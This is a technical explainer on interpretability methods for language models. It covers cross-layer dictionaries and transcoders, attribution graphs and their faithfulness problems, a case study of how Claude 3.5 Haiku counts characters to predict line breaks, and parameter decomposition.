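A dictionary fitted to one layer can't show how its features relate to those in the layers before and after, so researchers have built dictionaries that span many layers. In these, a cross-layer feature is a single entry for something that is present in, or produced by, more than one layer. Such dictionaries make explanations much shorter but can leave out steps in the model's computation.

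### Three ways to involve several layers

Suppose a text mentions Copenhagen and the model represents the country, Denmark. This could involve several layers in three ways:

- The feature persists. One MLP writes a "Denmark" direction to the residual stream, and it stays there because later layers only add to the stream.
- It is one stage of a longer computation. One layer writes "Copenhagen", a later layer reads that and writes "Denmark", and a third reads "Denmark" and writes "Danish".
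- Several layers assemble it from parts. Three MLPs each recognise Copenhagen and write "Denmark" at strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and none of them needs what the others wrote. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition.

If a feature persists across layers, SAEs trained on the residual stream must learn it again at each layer, so ten dictionaries may contain ten entries for the same feature. Transcoders avoid this duplication because they predict only what each MLP adds. If a computation happens in stages, separate entries are correct, but the lists don't show which entry leads to which. If several layers each contribute part of a feature, such as "Denmark", each layer's transcoder needs its own entry for it, even though the layers together produce a single feature.

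Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, suggest blocking a later layer from reading an earlier layer's output to test whether the two layers compute a feature in stages or each add part of it. If each layer adds part of the feature, it should survive because both still contribute, but a computation in stages should fail.

### Crosscoders

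Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It reads the activations x₁ to x_L from L layers and reconstructs all of them from one list of strengths:

f = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b)

x̂_l = D_l f + c_l

Each feature in a crosscoder has one strength but a separate direction for every layer, so a feature that persists across layers needs only one entry. Shi and colleagues report that, in an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features.

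In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested whether crosscoder features depend on several layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four small models, hid one layer at a time from the encoder and measured how much each feature's strength changed. They then divided the sum of these changes by the largest one, which gives 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all of them equally. In Pythia-410M the average was about 2, but applying the same measure to the lengths of the features' output directions gave a value above 7.

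If a feature persists unchanged, the crosscoder can read it at one layer and write it at all eight, so reading at only one layer isn't necessarily a failure. But an AI judge classed only 128–405 of the 16,384 features in each standard crosscoder as clearly about a concept. When Demou and colleagues tied the layers' weights together and randomly hid layers during training, the number rose to 1,195–3,319. The features that depended on many layers included one for US states and cities, while those that depended on one layer were for things such as digits and closing brackets.

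### Cross-layer transcoders

In the crosscoder above, a feature's strength can depend on layers later than the one it helps to reconstruct, so it can't stand in for the model's computation. A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, reads at one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. If x_l is the input to the MLP at layer l and y_l is its output, then

f_l = σ(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_{1→l} f₁ + D_{2→l} f₂ + … + D_{l→l} f_l

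Training minimises the squared error ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² summed over all layers, while keeping the number of active features low. In the example where three layers together build a "Denmark" feature, one entry can detect "Copenhagen" at the first layer and write to the outputs of all three, at strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

With the same number of features per layer, a CLT for a 36-layer model has almost ten times as many parameters as separate transcoders. The CLT has 36 encoder matrices and 36 × 37/2 = 666 decoder matrices, whereas separate transcoders have 36 of each.

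### From replacement model to attribution graph

Replacing every MLP with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in an 18-layer model, its most likely next token agreed with the original's on only about 50% of prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the copy exact:

1. They run the original model and save its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales vectors.
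2. They run the replacement model with these values fixed, and add the CLT's error, y_l − ŷ_l, at every layer and token position. The output now matches the original's.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to the input of every later one, both directly and through the fixed attention patterns.

The attribution graph has a node for each input token, active feature, error and output under study, and its arrows are these contributions.

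Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of features rather than errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. Both use each contribution's share of a node's input, which is its absolute size divided by the total absolute size of all contributions to that node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

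Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one feature, 30% directly from a token and 10% from an error, while the feature gets 70% from a token and 30% from an error. Then

replacement = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.83

Ameisen and colleagues used these scores to compare cross-layer and per-layer transcoders:

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
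| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The large gain in the replacement score comes mostly from the CLT's shorter paths. If 80% of the influence survives each step, 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 remains after 2.3 steps. If 78% survives, 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 remains after 3.7 steps. This rough calculation uses averages, but its results are close to both measured scores. The CLT was therefore only slightly better at explaining each step, and its higher score reflects a real advantage only if the model itself takes as few steps as the graph shows.

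In later work, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also report that CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with similar numbers of parameters, though not by a dramatic margin. On the same two models, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 in *CLT-Forge*. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained scored 0.62 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness, tested only on prompts where the model had correctly predicted the next token.

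A higher score can also accompany worse results on other measures of quality. Zhuo and colleagues found that a CLT with 32% of the variance unexplained had a slightly higher replacement score than one with 28%, which they attribute to the first CLT having more active features. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of per-layer transcoders further to match GPT-2's predictions, the predictions improved but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

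#### Checking the graph by intervention

A high score doesn't show that the replacement model computes its results by the same steps as the original. The degree to which it does, called mechanistic faithfulness, needs a different test. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the replacement model's predictions. The two agreed reasonably well in the layers just after the change, but the discrepancies grew over later layers. A graph's individual arrows are therefore more trustworthy than its predictions of an intervention's effects many layers later.

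Connections across layers can still add information that a list of labels lacks. Anthropic's May 2026 updates describe two CLT features that both seem to stand for "green" and are both active when a model is asked the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second mainly connects to later features for writing colours as codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

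A language model was given ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions and had to pick the feature in each group that would affect the answer. Its ranking score (0 is perfect) improved from 0.457 with example passages alone to 0.381 when each feature's downstream connections were added. The test was small and the gain modest, but the result suggests that connections help show what a feature does.

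### Shortcuts past intermediate steps

Ameisen and colleagues recognised that short paths could be misleading, and gave the example of a model that first represents Copenhagen and then derives Denmark from it. A CLT's "Copenhagen" feature could also write "Denmark" directly to the later layer, in which case the graph would show the two steps as one.

In a longer, hypothetical chain, layer 1 writes the feature "Copenhagen" at strength u, which is 1 if the text names the city and 0 otherwise. Layer 2 reads "Copenhagen" and writes "Denmark" at strength v = u. Layer 3 reads "Denmark" and writes "Danish" at strength w = ReLU(2v − 1).

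Per-layer transcoders need three active features to reproduce these steps. A CLT needs only one, which detects the city's name in layer 1 and writes u to all three layers. Both reconstruct every MLP output perfectly on the data, but they respond differently when someone changes "Denmark" before layer 3 reads it:

| Situation | "Danish" in the network | "Danish" in the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Text names Copenhagen | 1 | 1 |
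| Text doesn't name it | 0 | 0 |
| Text names it, "Denmark" removed | 0 | 1 |
| Text doesn't name it, "Denmark" added | 1 | 0 |

More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, and the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut.

Lange and colleagues showed that training can produce such a shortcut. They built by hand a two-layer network that checks whether a ≠ b and c ≠ d, where each of the four inputs is +1 or −1. The first layer computes ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1) and the same two quantities for c and d. The second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

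They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is 1, and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn the second step.

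#### Why training favours them

Once a CLT feature is active, training does little to discourage it from writing to more layers. In the usual design, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output directions joined into one long vector. Writing equally long vectors to nine layers makes that joined vector only √9 = 3 times as long as writing to one. A TopK CLT fixes the number of active features, and each feature counts once however many layers it writes to. Lange and colleagues suggest penalising the length at each layer separately, but a reader of their post who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

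In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah gives a reason to expect transcoders to stay close to the original model. They replace the model one step at a time, and sorting algorithms forced to match after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. This reasoning applies well to per-layer transcoders. A CLT must also match every layer's output, but it doesn't have to compute each layer's output from the previous one, as the two-layer network shows.

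Another reader asked whether a shortcut matters if it never leads to a wrong prediction on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two methods of multiplication can always give the same product and still work differently. The difference matters to anyone who wants to edit a model. In the Copenhagen chain, for example, the shortcut predicts the wrong result as soon as the middle step changes.

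#### Evidence from language models

Because nobody has a complete record of the correct steps in real models, Lange and colleagues looked for signs of shortcuts. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders' contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

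Shortcuts would cause this pattern, but so would correctly merging features that persist across layers or that several layers build together. The pattern also isn't universal. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, which averaged 10 active features per layer, the count peaked at 14.4 in layer 16 of 36. The early layers still had more active features than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest, and the last layer had only 0.9.

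In a case study, Lange and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 2B correctly continues a passage of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, they found one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

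The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features. Its graph connected the output mainly to features in the first two layers that responded to particular tokens or were nearly always active, which suggested that the model had memorised the passage. The interventions make the per-layer account more convincing here, because the verb features affect the model and work on other text. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT's account of this passage could be correct and that the intermediate structure could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

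Models may also take genuine shortcuts. In a graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", one path went from Dallas through "Texas" to Austin, and others went straight from Dallas to Austin. A direct arrow could therefore come from a shortcut in the model or from the dictionary. Researchers can test this by changing "Texas" in the original model and measuring how much the answer changes.

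### Do per-layer transcoders find the model's own parts?

A separate transcoder for each layer removes shortcuts between layers, but the features within a layer can still be wrong. Olah gave an example of a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on varied data learned these two parts for each coordinate. But when about 5% of the data was the single point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), it also learned a feature specifically for p, which could replace three other features at that point.

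Suppose this feature outputs (1, 1, 1) for p by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writing the result to all three coordinates. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the layer's true output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it uses one sum for all three coordinates, which the layer calculates independently.

This mistake shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to each input. In Olah's preliminary experiment, penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer largely removed the false feature. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition probably adds small derivatives that don't correspond to useful features.

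Another check compares transcoder features with the MLP's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Across 13 openly released transcoders, neuron features made up a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers. Only neuron features corresponded stably to something in the MLP. The other features varied more between training runs, didn't match the MLP's Jacobian and had moved less from their random starting values.

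Early work suggested that transcoders had a clear advantage over neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 picks a later year to complete a phrase about a war's dates. When fewer than 24 units of one MLP were kept, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than neurons did. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and traced circuits through the neurons themselves. This supports using neurons as features but makes the transcoder less necessary, because one could read the neurons directly.

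Features that don't match a neuron may still be real. A feature that the model spreads over ten neurons won't closely resemble any one of them, and researchers originally wanted transcoders for this case. Superposition could also explain some of the mismatch in the Jacobian. The variation between training runs is harder to dismiss and is a reason to test these features by intervention before relying on them. One could also start from the weights, as parameter decomposition does, instead of fitting a substitute for each layer.

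### Silent features and large errors

Attribution graphs include only active features, but suppressing a feature can also affect the model's output. Suppose a feature for declining to answer receives 1.2 from a feature for questions about people and −1.5 from one for famous names. Its total input is −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero, so the graph omits both the feature and the suppression that kept it inactive. Without the famous name, its activation would be 1.2, which might change the answer.

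Adding every inactive feature to a graph isn't practical. The Qwen3-8B transcoder has 32,768 features in each of 36 layers, about 1.18 million in all, of which 360 are active at each token. Nearly all the others are irrelevant to any given prompt. Lindsey and colleagues list finding the important suppressive connections as an open problem, because graphs show why a model behaved as it did but not why it didn't behave differently. Comparing two similar prompts can help if the missing feature is active on one of them, but the researcher has to know which prompts to compare.

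Error nodes are in the graph but have no interpretation. On prompts unlike the text used to train the dictionary, they can account for most of the influence on the output. Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes are often so common that researchers cannot trace the important circuits. Average scores for ordinary text may then be a poor guide to how much a graph explains, so researchers need to check the scores for the prompt they are investigating.

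## A worked case: how a model decides where to break a line

Plain text often has a maximum line width, such as 80 characters, and each line ends with a newline before exceeding it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these newlines. Their explanation involves a feature manifold, attention heads that compare two quantities, and a computation spread over several layers. It is one of the most complete accounts of a single behaviour in a production language model.

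The task is harder for a language model than for a person, who can see where the lines end. The model receives tokens, which vary in length, and nothing in the text states the width. To predict a newline correctly, it has to:

1. count the characters since the last newline;
2. infer the width from earlier lines;
3. work out how many characters remain;
4. judge whether the next word will fit, although that word isn't in the text yet.

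Suppose the line width is 40 characters and the current line has 34. If the next word is "aluminum", the model should predict a newline, because the word and the space before it take nine characters. If the next word is "tin", the model should continue the line.

### Why the count needs several dimensions

A linear probe can read the character count from Haiku's activations with an R² of 0.985. If counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the probe's typical error would be about five characters, enough to often misjudge whether a short word fits on the line, even though the high R² makes the count look like an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

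Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count and found that the averages lay on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Ten dictionary features cover this curve, each active over a limited range of counts that overlaps its neighbours' ranges.

One disadvantage of storing the count along a single direction comes from the rescaling that transformers apply before each layer reads a vector. Suppose the model stored the count i as a strength of i along one direction, and the rest of the activation, perpendicular to it, had a constant length of 10. Rescaling removes differences in overall length, so only the vector's direction would distinguish one count from another. Going from 1 character to 2 would turn the vector by 5.6°, but going from 100 to 101 would turn it by only 0.06°. Spacing the counts further apart would give limited help, because the vector can never turn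 more than 90° in total. Points on a curve that bends through several dimensions can all have similar lengths and still be well separated.

A one-dimensional count is also harder to compare with the line width. An attention score is a dot product between a query and a key, so for any given width, the score would be a linear function of the count. It could rise or fall steadily as the line gets longer, but it couldn't peak a few characters before the end.

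On a circle it can. Suppose each character advances the angle by 2°, both for the count i and for the width w, and the head's matrices turn the count forward by 10°, or five characters. The score is then

cos(2° × (i + 5 − w))

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. But this peak is very broad. With a width of 60, the score is 1 at 55 characters and still 0.98 at 50. Adding a second circle, on which each character advances the angle by 12°, makes it sharper:

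| Characters so far | Slow circle | Fast circle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 0.87 | −1.00 | −0.13 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| 55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The drawback is that counts 25 characters apart look more alike than they should, because the fast circle has come all the way around. Haiku's curve has a milder version of this pattern, which the researchers call ringing, though the curve isn't literally a pair of circles. As two counts move apart, the similarity between their activations falls, then rises slightly. They show that in a simple physical model, ringing is the best way to fit a curve with many distinguishable points into a few dimensions.

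The theory Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months also predicts ripples for words that name ordered quantities, such as years. Each extra wave in a word's vector makes a linear readout more precise. For a quantity with one underlying coordinate, the bound on the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions kept. But the theory starts from word statistics, so it doesn't directly explain a count the model computes from the text.

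### Building the count and comparing it with the width

Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve, and each contributes a piece. Five heads together give an R² of 0.93, and eleven give 0.97. The heads use the last newline as a reference point and account for the lengths of the tokens since then.

It makes sense that this takes several heads. If a head gradually shifts its attention from the newline to later tokens, and those tokens have similar value vectors, its output moves along a nearly straight line. Heads that make the shift at different distances from the newline can add up to a curved path. The count is therefore a feature that several components build together, and no single head's output contains the finished count.

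Later heads compare the count with the width, which has its own curve. A head's query and key matrices rotate one curve onto the other with an offset, much as in the example with circles. The head attends strongly to an earlier newline when the number of characters remaining falls within a particular range. The offset varies between heads, so together they cover more distances, and more precisely, than one head could. Their combined output represents the number of characters remaining. This number has a smaller range than the count, so its curve fits into fewer dimensions.

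One could expand this comparison, like other attention scores, into pairs of dictionary features, with one feature in each pair for a range of counts and the other for a range of widths. This would give a table of many weights, most of which follow from a single rotation.

### The decision

The model now has to compare the space remaining with the length of the word it expects next. It stores these two quantities in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

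Suppose the line has r characters left and the next word needs ℓ. If the model stored both numbers along the same direction, a later layer could recover only their sum. Three characters left with a word that needs eight would give the same sum as eight characters left with a word that needs three, although only the first case needs a newline. If the directions are perpendicular, a layer can compute ℓ − r with one weighted sum and predict a newline when the result is positive.

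In Haiku, both quantities lie on curves, but a flat boundary still separates most positions that need a newline from those that don't. Its AUC is 0.91, which means that 91% of the time, a random position that needs a newline scores higher than a random one that doesn't.

### Testing the account on Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the curve by removing the subspace that contains the count. This harmed predictions where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. We would expect this pattern if the subspace held the count and little else.

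The researchers also replaced the part of an activation in that subspace with the average for a different count. This raised or lowered the probability that the model predicted a newline, as if the line were longer or shorter than it was. The substitution is stronger evidence than the removal because it changes the prediction in a predictable direction.

The researchers also used the mechanism to design text that would mislead the model, which they compare to a visual illusion. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark the start of a new section. When inserted into ordinary wrapped text, they drew some of the counting heads' attention away from the last newline and disrupted the model's prediction of where the line should end. Most other pairs of characters had much less effect, so the two extra characters on the line can't explain the result. This is a more demanding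 test of the researchers' account than explaining correct answers, because it led them to an error they might not otherwise have looked for.

### Reproductions in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the same model. Several groups have looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models.

#### A simpler curve in Llama

The closest reproduction is by Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They wrapped web documents at widths of up to 300 characters and tested Llama-3.1-8B. The model's first predicted newline was off by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines.

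Llama also represents the count on a curve, but a simpler one. A linear probe reached an R² of at most 0.86, compared with 0.985 in Haiku. Three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variance of the average activations for counts up to 150. The curve makes about one full turn in two of these dimensions and rises steadily in the third, like a single coil of a spring. It doesn't continue into a second turn beyond 150 characters. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

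Removing the three dimensions raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. This agrees with the results for Haiku. Todd and colleagues also trained probes to read a helix from the activations, which gave three slightly different directions. Removing those had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, although the helix was clearly visible along them. The model can therefore depend more on one set of directions than on another, even when both show what looks like the same curve.

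They then tried to improve the model by training a small addition to its weights to move the activations closer to an ideal helix, without using the correct newline positions. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on the correct newlines.

The researchers regard this as support for the geometric account, but the experiment shows only that a better count helps Llama break lines, not that the model needs a helix to represent it. Training the model to represent the count more accurately along a single direction reduced the error to 7.9, so the helical shape added little. Imposing the helix on three random dimensions also reduced the error, to 10.6. When the researchers copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying the entire activation at that layer recovered the full improvement,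 so most of it must have come from changes outside the helix.

#### Counting down to other endings

The comparison step has a counterpart in a larger model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. By copying activations between prompts that asked for different lengths, they found that the model starts moving the target length to the token "-word" (as in "10-word sentence") at about layer 4 and last uses it there at layer 18.

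Only three attention heads in layer 18 read a substantial amount from that token. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle, and the third at the very end. Their total output rises smoothly as the sentence approaches its target length.

To examine the geometry, the researchers used prompts containing several random strings of equal length, from which the model can infer how long the next one should be. The model's representations of the inferred length and the current position lay on similar curves. Two of the three heads aligned these curves so that each position best matched the length equal to it. The third matched early positions to longer lengths, which fits its activity early in the sentence. The similarities also had the ringing pattern seen in Haiku. All three heads share one key matrix and so apply the same transformation to the target length, which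 means their different ranges must come from how they transform the current position.

The model stores the inferred length at the mark that closes each string. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those marks with ones from prompts with shorter strings, the model usually ended the next string at close to the shorter length. They then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output indicated that an ending was near, and found the ends of cryptographic hashes, DNA sequences, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. They selected these examples by hand from the search results, so the examples show the variety of contexts but not how often the heads are important in each.

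This is good evidence that the comparison mechanism isn't specific to Haiku or to line breaks. But Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the original study and knew which structure to look for, so it isn't a fully independent check.

#### Other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for the same structures for other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, with mixed results. For the depth of nested brackets and the column of a table, one dimension accounted for over 90% of the variance of the average activations. Indentation in code needed two or three dimensions, and the size of a number needed four or five, with no clear order.

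The main dimension in the bracket result may largely distinguish being inside brackets from being outside them, rather than track exact depth. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 had its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical. Probes identified the exact depth only 53–57% of the time on new text.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each head's query matrix rearranges the distances between values, on a scale where 0 means the pattern of distances is unchanged. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen but 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's heads kept the levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's heads rearranged the distances almost as strongly but lost the order, so a high score isn't evidence of a useful rotation. Their interventions tested only whether a probe could still read the quantity, not whether the model's output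 changed.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues consider the feature and geometric descriptions to be dual, meaning that each can be translated into the other. The features divide the curve into stretches, and their strengths give approximate coordinates along it. For example, if one feature is strongest at 40 characters and the next at 60, and both are equally active, the count is probably about 50. In the feature description, ringing is the interference between directions that aren't quite perpendicular.

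Defenders of dictionaries can count the Haiku study as a success. The researchers found features for the character count, the line width and the approaching end of the line before they knew about any curves. They learned from those features which quantities to look for, and the overlap between neighbouring features suggested a continuous structure. Someone with only the raw activations would have had little reason to average them by the number of characters since the last newline.

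But correct labels for all ten count features would not show that a head rotates their curve onto another one, why the offset matters, or how several heads combine to give a finer estimate. The researchers worked this out from the heads' weights and the positions of the feature directions relative to one another. They describe the fragmentation into many small features and interactions as "a kind of complexity tax on the interpretation". Describing the curve makes the interpretation simpler, because one rotation replaces many connections between features.

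To find this shorter description, one must already suspect that the model counts characters, because plotting the curve requires grouping activations by character count. Gurnee and colleagues call their work "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and ask for methods that would find such structures automatically. The LessWrong essay *the future of interpretability is geometric* goes further and argues that SAEs alone can't reveal complex geometric structures. That is true of a list of features read one at a time, but in this case the dictionary made the geometric search possible.

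Character counts are also unusually convenient to study. Researchers can calculate the correct count at every token, generate as many examples as they like and check whether a newline is in the right place. For a variable such as how much a model trusts its user, they would have no known values to sort the activations by, and might have only the features to work from.

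## Mechanisms described in the weights

In the line-breaking study, a dictionary identified the character count and the line width, but the rotation that compares them was in the attention heads' weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input, and treats each part as a candidate mechanism. Goodfire, which develops such methods, describes a model's parameters as its "source code". On this analogy, activations are the values that a program's variables take during one run, and a list of those values doesn't show what the program does with them. But weights aren't written for people to read, so it is hard to find a split that is meaningful.

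### Splitting a matrix into parts

The simplest part of a weight matrix has rank one. It reads the input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Every matrix is a sum of such parts, so its output for an input x is

Wx = (v₁ · x)u₁ + (v₂ · x)u₂ + …

If x is perpendicular to v₂, the second part writes nothing. It is idle on that input, and deleting it makes no difference.

Bushnaq's imaginary model of animals, in which a bear had size 0.8 and furriness 0.6, shows what this can add to a dictionary. No single dictionary suited both the circuit that read the bear direction and the one that read furriness. Now suppose that one matrix supplies both circuits. Its rows are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and it splits into two parts:

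- Part 1 reads along (0.8, 0.6), the bear direction, and writes to the first output.
- Part 2 reads along (0, 1), the furriness direction, and writes to the second output.

For a bear, part 1 writes 1 and part 2 writes 0.6, the values the two circuits should receive. Nothing is counted twice, because the parts must add up to the matrix, not to the activation. Part 2 writes 0 for the input (1, 0), which represents size without furriness, and part 1 writes 0 for (0.6, −0.8).

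We can also split the same matrix in other ways. For example, one part could read size and write (0.8, 0), while the other reads furriness and writes (0.6, 1), so we need further conditions to choose between the two splits.

### Four demands

Parameter decomposition makes four demands:

- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them for any one input.
- Removing the idle parts, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
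- Each part is simple, which usually means that it has low rank.

The first requirement distinguishes this approach from transcoders, which replace a layer with a substitute that may work differently. The fourth rules out the trivial answer of treating the whole network as a single part, which would satisfy the other three.

The second demand can favour one of the two splits of the bear matrix, but which one depends on the inputs. The first split needs both parts on (0, 1) and only one on (0.6, −0.8), while the second needs one part on (0, 1) and both on (0.6, −0.8). A dataset full of inputs like (0, 1) would therefore favour the second split, which reads size and furriness separately, even if later circuits treat the bear direction as special.

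### Why "any combination" matters

Suppose we add two useless parts to the first split. One reads size and writes (5, 5), and the other reads size and writes (−5, −5), so the parts still sum to the original matrix. On the input (1, 0), part 1 alone produces the correct output, (0.8, 0), and this explanation passes if we test it by removing every other part. But if we remove only the part that writes (5, 5), the output becomes (−4.2, −5), because both extra parts were active and had been cancelling each other.

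The same thing can happen with many small effects. Suppose an explanation lists 100 parts as idle, but 50 of them each raise the score of the correct answer by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 doesn't change the score. Removing each one with a probability of one half typically changes it by about 0.5. An adversary can lower it by 5 by removing only the 50 parts that raise it. Saying that an explanation survives the adversary is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that it reproduces the output once.

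In a comment on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, one of the method's developers wrote that cancellation was the reason for moving first to random and then to adversarial removal. The developer explained that anyone who completely deletes many nodes from a very large graph can get almost any result with very few nodes left, by choosing deletions whose effects cancel.

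The adversary must also be limited, because in a network with superposition, an idle part still picks up slight interference from other features. An adversary that could tailor its removals to each input could combine hundreds of these small errors and make a correct explanation fail. The developers therefore make it choose one scheme for a whole batch of inputs, which specifies the parts to remove whenever they aren't needed according to the explanation.

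### Three versions of the method

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. Lee Sharkey, one of its developers, explained it to Filan (2025), in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP. Each training step has four stages:

1. Run the network with all the parts added together.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each part influenced the output.
3. Run it again with only the k most influential parts.
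4. Adjust those parts so that the second output moves closer to the original network's.

Other terms in the training keep the parts adding up to the weights and keep their rank low.

The developers tested the method on networks whose correct decomposition they knew. One network compressed 40 inputs, few of them present at once, into 10 dimensions and then recovered them. Its correct decomposition has one part per input, and the method found it with the right settings. But the developers chose k by searching for the value that gave the known decomposition, which isn't possible for a language model.

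Gradients also poorly predict the effect of removing a part entirely. Sharkey's example was an attention head that already gives one position nearly all its attention. If that position scores 10 and its only competitor scores 0, it gets 99.995% of the attention. Based on the gradient, reducing the score from 10 to 0 would lower that share by about 0.05 percentage points, but it would actually fall by about 50.

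In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with actual removals. For each input, a small additional network predicts an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 for every part. Training then multiplies part i by

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ

where rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 may appear at any strength, so the output has to come out right whether it is there or not. A penalty on the importances pushes the network to call as few parts important as it can. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that this was less sensitive to settings than the first version and better at finding the known mechanisms in toy models, although the models were only slightly larger than before.

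The adversarial version followed in April 2026, when Bushnaq and colleagues published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting parts include those mentioned earlier that act across several attention heads to attend to recent tokens. Stacking the query matrices of all the heads in a layer into a single matrix lets one rank-one part write to several heads at once, so there is no need to assume that a mechanism fits inside one head.

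### What happens to a circle

Sharkey told Filan that the weekday circle partly motivated the method, because a single rank-two part could process the whole plane. The adversarial version uses rank-one parts, so a plane again needs at least two, and someone has to notice that they belong together.

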